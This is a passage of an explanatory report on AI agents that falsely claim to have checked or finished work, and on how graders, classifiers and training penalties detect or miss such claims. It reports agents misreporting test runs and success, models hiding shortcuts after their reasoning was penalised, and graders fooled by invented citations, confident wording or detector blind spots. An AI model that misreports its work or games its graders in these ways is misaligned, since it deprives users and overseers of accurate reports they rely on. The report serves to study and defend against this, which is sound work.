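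In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could also operate the device and see whether the problem remained. This may have discouraged false reports, but Advani treats it as a hypothesis because only one of the three domains worked this way. Models also differed widely, with false successes making up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. In its written reasoning, Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to infer that an action must have worked instead of checking.

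### Why the judges missed them

Advani asked five AI judges, all now old models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini), whether the agent had completed the task and how confident they were. Advani scored the judges by AUROC, which here is the chance that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect judge scores 1.

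Even with a checklist or the full specification of the task, no judge scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5's 0.640.

Advani's main explanation is that the judges took confident closing language as evidence of success. A good judge would recognize a failure whether the agent admitted it or claimed success. But three judges that Advani examined more closely gave failure scores 0.27 to 0.36 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the agent claimed success than when it admitted failure.

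This gap doesn't isolate the effect of confident wording, because an admission is good evidence of failure. Advani came closer with a small test, using GPT-4o to rewrite the last message in each of 50 honest failures as a confident report of success and leaving the rest of the run unchanged. As graders, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdict on 11 (24%) of the 45 runs that had originally contained an explicit admission.

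Confident wording can't be the whole explanation. When Advani removed the agent's last message, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose only from 0.576 to 0.640, its best result, and DeepSeek-R1's fell slightly. The judges also failed on AppWorld, where they saw a list of the agent's actions but no closing message, and the best score was 0.54. Advani thinks the judges took long lists of actions as a sign that the agent had finished the job.

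### Simple classifiers and their limits

Much simpler programs did better. Advani trained text classifiers on runs with known outcomes. The classifiers counted words and word pairs, gave more weight to those rare across the collection, and learned which ones went with false success. They scored about 0.83 on tau2-bench tasks that were not in their training data. On AppWorld, a classifier that used only the sequence of actions scored 0.95. It learned, for example, that an agent that repeatedly looked at payment records without changing anything was likely reporting a false success.

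When a tau2-bench classifier flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. Half of its flags were false alarms, so Advani recommends using it to choose which runs a person should review.

Part of the advantage on tau2-bench may come from recognising the type of task. Telecom runs made up 44% of the successes but only 2% of the false successes, so a program that only recognised telecom runs would score about 0.71. When Advani trained classifiers on airline tasks and tested them on retail, or the reverse, they averaged only 0.66 to 0.70. One of them rose to 0.83 with 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain.

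The classifiers therefore depend on someone having checked the outcomes of similar runs. They also learn which wording and behaviour accompany false success, so they can't confirm whether a particular refund exists. An agent trained to avoid their flags could change only how it writes.

### Newer judges and coding agents

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) found that an agent's own report did not detectably make any of three newer AI judges more likely to accept a failed software fix. The judges decided whether changes to software had fixed reported faults, and Li compared their verdicts with the results of the projects' tests. Li randomly chose whether to include the agent's report (its final message) alongside the code.

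The judges could see the code, so the message may have added little. But they could still be fooled, and they accepted more failed fixes from more capable agents, even after Li accounted for the task. In a follow-up with eight versions of another agent, the average correlation between capability and false acceptance was 0.94. Better agents probably write wrong code that looks more plausible, as the trained programming model did in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

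### Fake authority and confident wording

The agents in Advani's data chose their own wording, so it could vary along with everything else in a run. Other researchers have added reassurance to answers to see how the grader responds. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, asked AI judges to choose between two answers, then added an invented citation to one and asked again. ChatGPT kept its original choice in 66.2% of cases and Claude 3.5 in 86.5%.

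Some of those changes are noise, because judges don't always give the same verdict twice. When the researchers repeated the question without adding anything, ChatGPT kept its choice in 90.6% of cases and Claude 3.5 in 91.5%. The citation therefore reduced how often the judges kept their choice by about 24 percentage points for ChatGPT, 5 for Claude 3.5 and only 1 for GPT-4-Turbo. Invented books and quotations swayed the judges more than invented web addresses did.

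In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test on newer models, using 500 pairs of answers to factual questions. In one version, they added made-up studies and institutions to the wrong answer and left the right one plain. In another, they made the wrong answer assertive ("It is definitively established that...") and the right one tentative. The table shows how often each judge chose the right answer.

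| Judge | Confident wording | Fake authority | Fake authority, after a warning | Fake authority, after self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0% | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92.8% | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

Confident wording can't have misled these judges often, since all three were right more than 92% of the time. Fake authority was far more effective, and left Gemma 4 no more accurate than chance. Both sets of questions came from the same source, so the judges could probably have answered most of them correctly without the invented studies. If these results carry over to training, a model would be rewarded more for writing "research shows" than "I'm certain".

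The warning told the judge about the bias before it chose. In the self-critique, the judge checked its first choice for bias and then decided again. Claude Opus 4.6 initially got 106 pairs wrong. The warning corrected 62 of them, and the self-critique corrected 28. When the self-critique failed, the judge typically identified the citation as invented and the claim as false, but still concluded that its choice had been unbiased.

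Developers may not know which bias to warn a grader about. When Yin and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to look for "any systematic bias" without naming one, its accuracy on fake authority rose only from 78.8% to 80.8%.

The test also can't show whether a warned judge unfairly penalizes correct answers that cite real sources. The wrong answer always had the citation, so a judge that rejected every answer with a citation would have scored 100%. Before using such a warning in training, developers would need to test it on correct answers with real sources, or they might teach a model to stop citing real sources.

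### Why persuasion sometimes fails

Persuasion alone can fail to sway an AI grader. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested fixed texts, submitting each one as the reply to all 805 instructions in a standard test. One text listed accuracy, relevance and completeness with a tick beside each, and added that the response "should be rated highly according to the assessment rubric". A GPT-4 judge preferred it to real answers less than 1% of the time. Other texts won far more often, but by confusing the judge about where each answer began and ended.

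The failed text made almost the same claim as the physics answer that scored 1.000. Several differences could explain the opposite results:

- The GPT-4 judge had a real answer beside the empty one, while the physics judge scored one answer alone.
- The physics answer at least discussed the right topic, while the constant text ignored the question.
- Training had shaped the physics answer around what its judge rewarded. Zheng and colleagues wrote their persuasive texts without that feedback.
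- The judges were different models.

No study has varied these one at a time. Scoring each answer on its own doesn't always make a grader easy to mislead. In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), judges scored single answers from 1 to 10 using a detailed rubric. Adding irrelevant or incorrect references to authority cut GPT-4o's average from 9.12 to 3.94, about as much as adding factual errors did.

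That result is hard to interpret because Gao and colleagues kept only altered answers that GPT-4o first scored at 9 or above. But it shows that a reference can count against an answer when the grader notices that it doesn't belong. The fake studies in Yin and colleagues' work, by contrast, were on topic.

The best evidence on what protects a grader comes from experiments that kept the judge and the answers the same and changed only the instructions. Telling the physics judge to ignore bare claims roughly halved the average score, and warning judges about fake authority corrected many of their errors. For its final results, *OPD Before RL* also required a second judge to quote the passage that met each content criterion, and checked that the quotation appeared in the answer. A model can't pass that test just by saying it has included a derivation, although it could still supply a wrong one.

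A grader may not use the extra evidence it is given. Advani's judges could read the results of the agents' actions and still missed most false successes. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a judge that had the correct solution for comparison but kept rewarding empty openings such as "Let's solve this problem step by step" until training collapsed.

Graders seem to do better when they have to compare a specific claim with a specific record, as FaithDetector does with agents' logs. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) uses a similar method. A program records which files the agent opened, and an AI judge then decides whether the agent claims in its report to have read in full any files it never opened. The judge therefore only has to interpret the report's wording.

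Without such a record, an AI grader is no better placed than a user to tell whether a check took place.

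## How can wording that discourages checking be measured and penalised?

A developer that wants fewer false reassurances has to measure how often its models write them, whether its graders reward them, and whether they change what users do. Frequency alone is not enough, because users may ignore a common phrase, and a grader may reward a rare one so heavily that further training would make it common.

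### Counting phrases and their evidence

The simplest test is to collect a sample of answers, mark every reassurance phrase, and look for the evidence that should go with it, such as a log or a link. To test stated confidence, the developer has to group answers by how sure they sound and calculate the share of correct answers in each group.

Suppose a developer takes 1,000 answers from each of two coding models and compares every claim of checking with the logs.

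| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims of checking | 400 | 50 |
| Log supports the claim | 300 | 38 |
| Log contradicts the claim | 60 | 10 |
| Log is missing or inconclusive | 40 | 2 |
| Share of claims that the log contradicts | 15% | 20% |
| Contradicted claims per 100 answers | 6 | 1 |

Model B's claims are less reliable, but users of model A see six times as many false claims. A developer could make either model look better by publishing only one of the last two rows. Developers should also count the checks that a model ran but didn't report, because a model can avoid false claims by never mentioning its checks.

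Software can find likely reassurance phrases, but people need to review a sample of the matches because some aren't reassurance. A person or program also has to open the links, since invalid ones can reassure users too.

### Adding one phrase to an answer

A developer can test whether a grader rewards a phrase by having it score the same answer with and without the phrase. Leng, Huang and colleagues ran this test with numerical confidence scores in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024). They took pairs of answers in which one was known to be better and made two copies of each answer, one with a random confidence score from 7 to 10 and one with a random score from 0 to 3.

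The reward models consistently gave a higher score to the copy with the higher number, whether the answer was the better or the worse of its pair. When Leng and colleagues gave high numbers to the worse answers and low numbers to the better ones, the models scored the worse answer higher much more often.

A preference for confidence is a fault only when the answer is wrong. Fein and colleagues set out how a grader that can tell right from wrong should rank four versions of an answer, from best to worst:

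1. right and direct
2. right and hedged
3. wrong and hedged
4. wrong and direct

Claims to have checked an answer need a different standard, because "I ran the tests" can be false even when the answer is right. How such a claim should affect the score depends on what the grader can see.

| What the grader sees | How the sentence should change the score |
|---|---|
| A log of a matching test run | No change, or a small increase |
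| A complete log with no test run | A decrease |
| No log | No change |

A grader with no log of the tests shouldn't give credit for a sentence claiming they were run, even if answers that mention tests are usually better, because a model could earn that credit just by writing the sentence.

When developers insert a reassurance phrase into an answer to see how a reward model's score changes, they should compare it with the same answer containing a neutral sentence of the same length, because length alone can change the score. Fein and colleagues found that an older reward model scored long answers higher, while several newer ones scored them lower. Developers should also try deleting reassurance phrases that a model wrote itself, since an inserted sentence may not fit the answer around it.

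Small effects matter because a phrase that raises the score by only 0.2 can still become common in training. If the change in score varies between answers with a standard deviation of 1, a developer needs about 1,500 answers to estimate the average change to within 0.05 either way. This takes little work because a reward model can score the answers automatically.

### Measuring what readers do

A grader's scores don't show how a phrase affects users. In *REL-A.I*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers should judge an AI's expressions of confidence by whether people rely on them. Their method adapts the trivia game with an AI called Marvin. Players see only the opening words of an answer, such as "I'm pretty sure it's", and score points as before by choosing well between relying on the AI and looking up the answer later.

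Each player meets at least two AI agents that differ in one respect, so the researchers can compare the same person's choices with each. In three experiments with 50 people each, they found that the same words had different effects in different settings.

An experiment compared two agents, one that mixed moderately confident phrases with very confident ones and one that mixed them with doubtful ones. People relied on the moderately confident phrases about 5 percentage points more often when they came from the agent that also used doubtful ones. People relied on 58.5% of moderately confident phrases when the question was about mathematics and 49.6% when it was about law.

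Greetings had a smaller effect. When an agent opened half its answers with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!", ratings of its warmth rose by 33%, but reliance rose by only 1.7%. Zhou and colleagues also report a 30% difference in reliance between people who saw the agent as more competent and those who saw it as less competent. This difference is a correlation, so it doesn't show that a greeting would raise reliance by a similar amount.

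These results suggest a problem with any fixed list of forbidden phrases. If a developer trains a model to stop writing "I'm certain", users may start to read "I'm pretty sure" as the model's strongest assurance.

Like the original game, Rel-A.I. measures intentions rather than actual checking, and players' scores didn't affect their pay. To measure verification, a developer could keep the two agents but let people open sources and run tests, and log what they do. Both agents would be equally accurate, but one would claim to have checked every answer and the other would never say so. The developer should compare how often people check each agent's answers, separately for right and wrong ones, because a phrase that reduces checking mainly on right answers may save users time.

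Developers who measure this wording may not like the results, because users may prefer a confident agent. In Rel-A.I., 74% of people were willing to work with the confident agent again, compared with 39.8% for the doubtful one.

### Why a penalty on words fails

Suppose a developer learns that "I ran the tests" makes users check less, and subtracts 0.3 from the reward whenever the sentence appears. The penalty is the same whether or not the agent actually ran the tests. Agents therefore learn to stop mentioning tests, and users lose true reports that could have saved them work.

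A model can also avoid forbidden phrases by hedging everything. Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding only the absence of false claims encourages agents to leave things out. In one of their cases, an agent said it had added a tooltip in seven places, but one of the seven, a chart button, didn't have it. A good correction would keep the true part of the claim and point out that the button had no tooltip. An agent that withdrew the whole claim would avoid the error, but the user would not know what it had done.

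A word list would miss some forms of reassurance. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) found that models often support an answer with an invented memory, such as "I remember seeing this movie on the big screen". This makes the model sound like a witness without using any word for certainty. Long explanations and plain statements can also reassure people.

Penalising what a model writes about its behaviour can also hide the behaviour without stopping it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

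A model's written reasoning is sometimes the best evidence that it falsely claimed to have checked something. Anthropic learned from such reasoning, for example, that Claude Opus 5 had skipped a test. Penalising such admissions would teach a model to leave them out. Penalising the final report whenever the reasoning contradicts it could have the same effect, because the model would gain by hiding the contradiction. A log of the agent's actions is a safer basis for the penalty because the model doesn't write it.

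### Penalising claims that the evidence doesn't support

Developers' written rules already prohibit false claims of checking. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to be honest about what it did and didn't do, how confident it is, and any mistakes it made. In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models that, by default, they should not mislead users by making false statements or withholding important information. Reporting a test that was never run would break both rules. Yang and colleagues note that OpenAI also asks coding agents, in its prompting guidance, to report the commands they ran and the results.

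To enforce such rules in training, a developer has to make false claims cost more than they gain. Suppose a false claim of checking adds 0.2 to the reward, and a detector catches 87% of false claims, about the share that FaithDetector caught. If the developer subtracts a penalty p for each one it catches, a false claim gains on average

0.2 − 0.87p

This is below zero when p is more than 0.2 ÷ 0.87, or about 0.23.

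FaithDetector also wrongly flagged about 2.2% of true claims, so with a penalty of 0.23 per flag, each true claim loses about 0.005 on average. That is small if each true claim also earns 0.2. But a report with 20 true claims would lose about 0.10 on average, so if extra claims earned nothing, an agent would score better by reporting less. Developers can prevent this by giving credit for claims that the log supports.

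### Why 0.23 may be too low

The calculation assumes that a detector has the same 87% chance of catching each false claim. In practice, it may always catch some kinds of false claim and always miss others, and training will then favour the kinds it misses.

Shapira and colleagues' result for preference training, which compares the average of e^(reward/β) with and without a behaviour, shows how much this matters. If answers without a false claim score 0, and the detector always misses the same 13% of false claims, then false claims become less common only if

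0.13 × e^(0.2/β) + 0.87 × e^((0.2 − p)/β) < 1

As before, smaller values of β allow training to change the model more.

| β | Smallest penalty that makes false claims less common | Average loss for each true claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.005 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.006 |
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.011 |
| 0.05 | No penalty is large enough | – |

With β = 0.05, training multiplies the odds of each missed claim by about 55. Even if the penalty eliminated every false claim that the detector can catch, the odds of a false claim would still rise about sevenfold.

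Real training only approximates this ideal solution, so a model might not exploit the gap fully. But the calculation shows that a detector's accuracy before training is a poor guide to its accuracy afterwards. The developer therefore needs people to label new reports from the trained model. The developer could also keep a second detector out of training and check whether the two start to disagree.

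If claims are audited at random, a model can't learn which ones will escape the audit, though it could still learn to write claims that the auditors misjudge. Suppose people compare one in ten claims with the log and catch 95% of the false ones they see. A false claim then has a 9.5% chance of being caught, so the penalty has to be above about 2.1 to deter it. Large, rare penalties make the reward noisier, so training may need more examples.

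Signed receipts for tool calls could make detection easier by showing whether a check took place. The detector would then only have to determine whether the check supports the claim.

### Scoring the report separately from the work

The quality of an agent's work can differ from the quality of its report, so Yang and colleagues suggest scoring the two separately. To test a grader, they would keep the work the same and change only the report. For the payroll script, each report could describe the same hypothetical work, in which the agent fixed the overtime rule but ran only 12 of the 48 tests.

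| Report | Score for the work | Score for the report |
|---|---|---|
| "I ran the full test suite and every test passes." | Same | Low |
| "The 12 overtime tests pass. I haven't run the other 36." | Same | High |
| "I made some changes, but they may not work." | Same | Lower than for the accurate report |

The last report contains no false statement, but it leaves out what the user needs to know. A grader that scored it as highly as the accurate report would teach agents to hedge.

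Yang and colleagues give a similar rewrite for the agent that tested a plugin only with a stand-in for the real program, OpenCode. The rewritten report would give the result of that test and add "Startup in OpenCode remains to be checked," which tells the user which check to run. Yang and colleagues have not tested whether training on such scores makes reports more accurate, or whether better reports change what users do.

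### Rewarding the right amount of confidence

A log can't show whether "I'm fairly sure" is justified. Researchers have tried basing rewards on whether a model's stated confidence matches the correctness of its answer.

Leng and colleagues propose two changes to PPO, a standard algorithm for training a model on a reward. One of them, PPO-M, retrains the reward model on pairs of answers, one better than the other. Each answer appears with a high confidence score and with a low one. The reward model learns to give the better answer a higher reward when its confidence score is high, and the worse answer a higher reward when its score is low.

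The other, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores. With the setting that Leng and colleagues used, their formula simplifies to

adjusted reward = A + 2s(q − A)

where q is the score of the answer without its stated confidence, A is a running average of such scores, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. Suppose the average is 1.0. A poor answer that scores 0.6 gets 0.2 if the model says it is completely sure, and 1.0 if it expresses no confidence at all. A good answer that scores 1.4 gets 1.8 with full confidence and 1.0 with none. Stating high confidence is therefore like placing a larger bet on the answer.

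But this bet rewards extreme confidence levels. If an answer's expected score is even slightly above average, the model does best by claiming 100% confidence, and if it is below average, by claiming none. In Leng and colleagues' experiments, both methods still reduced calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. On school mathematics problems, PPO-M reduced it by 6.44 percentage points compared with ordinary PPO and raised accuracy by 2.73 points. General chat ability stayed about the same.

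Neither method requires knowing the right answers, so both are easy to apply. But both count an answer as good if a reward model or rater prefers it. If a wrong answer looks convincing, they will reward the AI model for sounding sure of it.

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a reward that favours accurate probabilities. A model writes a paragraph, and a reader uses it to estimate the probability of each possible answer to a related question. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gives to the known right answer.

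Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model's choice is right 60% of the time. If the wording leads readers to put 90% on that choice, the average reward is

0.6 × ln 0.9 + 0.4 × ln 0.1 = −0.98

If the wording leads users to put 60% on the answer, the average reward is −0.67, the best possible without the model becoming more accurate. Unlike PPO-C, this reward encourages the model to express moderate confidence when that is accurate.

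Band and colleagues first taught the model to express such degrees of confidence. They had it write many paragraphs on the same subject, which another AI combined into one that expressed more confidence in claims that appeared more often. They trained the model on these summaries, then trained it further with the logarithmic reward, using a trained program as the reader.

Both people and AI readers made better-calibrated estimates from this model's paragraphs than from those of a model trained only to be accurate, with similar or better accuracy. Calibration also improved on science questions and short biographies, which were not part of the training.

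The biographies also show how a model can be confident without telling the reader much. In one about the racing car designer Rory Byrne, the model gave 75% confidence to a claim about the teams he had worked for, and used "certain" only for the claim that he had had a profound impact on Formula 1 cars. Band and colleagues found that their models made more of these less precise claims, which are easier to get right.

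Well-calibrated wording could help users decide when to check, but these tests are too coarse to show that it does. In the payroll example, checking is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 2.8%. Band and colleagues sorted readers' estimates into 10 or 20 ranges of confidence. Even with 20 ranges, an answer with a 1% chance of error falls into the same range as one with a 4% chance, although only the second is worth checking.

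### Training a model to expect a listener

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues developed LACIE, a method that rewards a model according to whether a listener makes the right decision. They had a model write ten responses to each of 10,000 trivia questions. A second model, playing the listener, accepted or rejected each response. The researchers had removed the answer itself, so the listener had to judge by the wording around it.

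They then trained the first model to prefer these results, from best to worst:

1. The listener accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one.
2. The listener rejects a right answer.
3. The listener accepts a wrong answer.

The researchers then had five people judge answers from before and after training, leaving out questions whose answers the people already knew. The five people accepted 32 of 42 wrong answers from the original model but only 17 of 41 from the trained one. They accepted almost the same number of right answers from each (31 of 37 before training and 30 of 37 after).

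Part of this improvement probably came from the model declining to answer more often. In a larger automatic test, the share of questions it left unanswered rose from 0.8% to 25.3%. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, its truthfulness score rose from 0.27 to 0.55, while its informativeness score fell from 0.99 to 0.90.

The trained model also sounded more authoritative when it was right. When asked which month Pearl Harbor was attacked, it correctly answered December with 100% confidence and gave the reason "Pearl Harbor. Duh." Stengel-Eskin and colleagues acknowledge that users may find this tone off-putting.

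These results are promising but come from a small study with a model that is now old. The study also measured whether people accepted answers, so they may have rejected the doubtful ones without checking them. That would be fine in a trivia game, but a payroll clerk who rejects an answer still needs to find the correct one.

### Ratings from people who know what happened

Raters can judge reassurance better if they see its consequences. In *RLHS*, Liang and colleagues tested their shopping assistants on 200 people. Some used an assistant trained on ratings given after the outcome was known, and the others used one trained on ratings given at the end of the conversation.

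| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate (returning the product) | 64% | 23% |
| Value of the decision to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |

Customers rated the two assistants about equally at the end of the conversation, so those ratings could not have shown which one served them worse. They saw the difference only after they learned what they had bought.

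Liang and colleagues explain that this works because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the assistant says. An assistant can call a screen 8K and raise a customer's hopes, but that doesn't change which screen arrives. Even a simulation with some errors gives the assistant no reason to mislead, as long as the assistant's words can't influence those errors.

Developers could do something similar with the payroll script by running it on last month's hours, comparing the result with the correct wages, and showing raters which workers it would have paid wrongly. This is harder for medical or legal advice, where the outcome may take years or depend on many other things.

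Raters can also check the work themselves if they have the tools and time. But they need the right checks, since the judges in Wen and colleagues' experiment ran their own tests and still approved many wrong programs. At 5 minutes per answer, carefully checking 10,000 pairs of answers would take almost 1,700 hours, so developers may want raters to check only a sample and use software for the rest.

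### Which remedies deal with false claims of checking?

Most of these methods reward wording that fits the answer or its outcome, but they don't establish whether the model did what it said it did. If the assistant says it ran the full test suite on the payroll script but ran nothing, these methods could still reward the claim because the script is correct.

| Remedy | What developers need | What happens to the false claim |
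|---|---|---|
| Leng and colleagues' PPO-M and PPO-C | Better and worse answers, or a reward model | Nothing, because they adjust only for stated confidence |
| Linguistic calibration | Known answers and a simulated reader | It gains if it makes the reader surer of the right answer |
| LACIE | Known answers and a simulated listener | It gains if it persuades the listener to accept |
| Later ratings, as in *RLHS* | A way to observe or simulate outcomes | It can still gain, because the outcome is good |
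| Raters with the test log | The log and time to read it | It loses if the rater notices |
| Penalty for unsupported claims | A complete log and a reliable detector | It loses if the detector catches it |

Training with linguistic calibration or LACIE could teach a model to write "I ran the tests" to mean "I'm confident". If the sentence then appeared mostly with right answers, it would help users decide which answers to check, even though it was often false. But it would still mislead anyone who needed to know whether the tests had run, such as an auditor or a colleague about to change the script. Another agent taking over the work might also skip the tests because it read that they had passed. Developers who use these methods to calibrate stated confidence therefore still need to compare claims of checking with the log.
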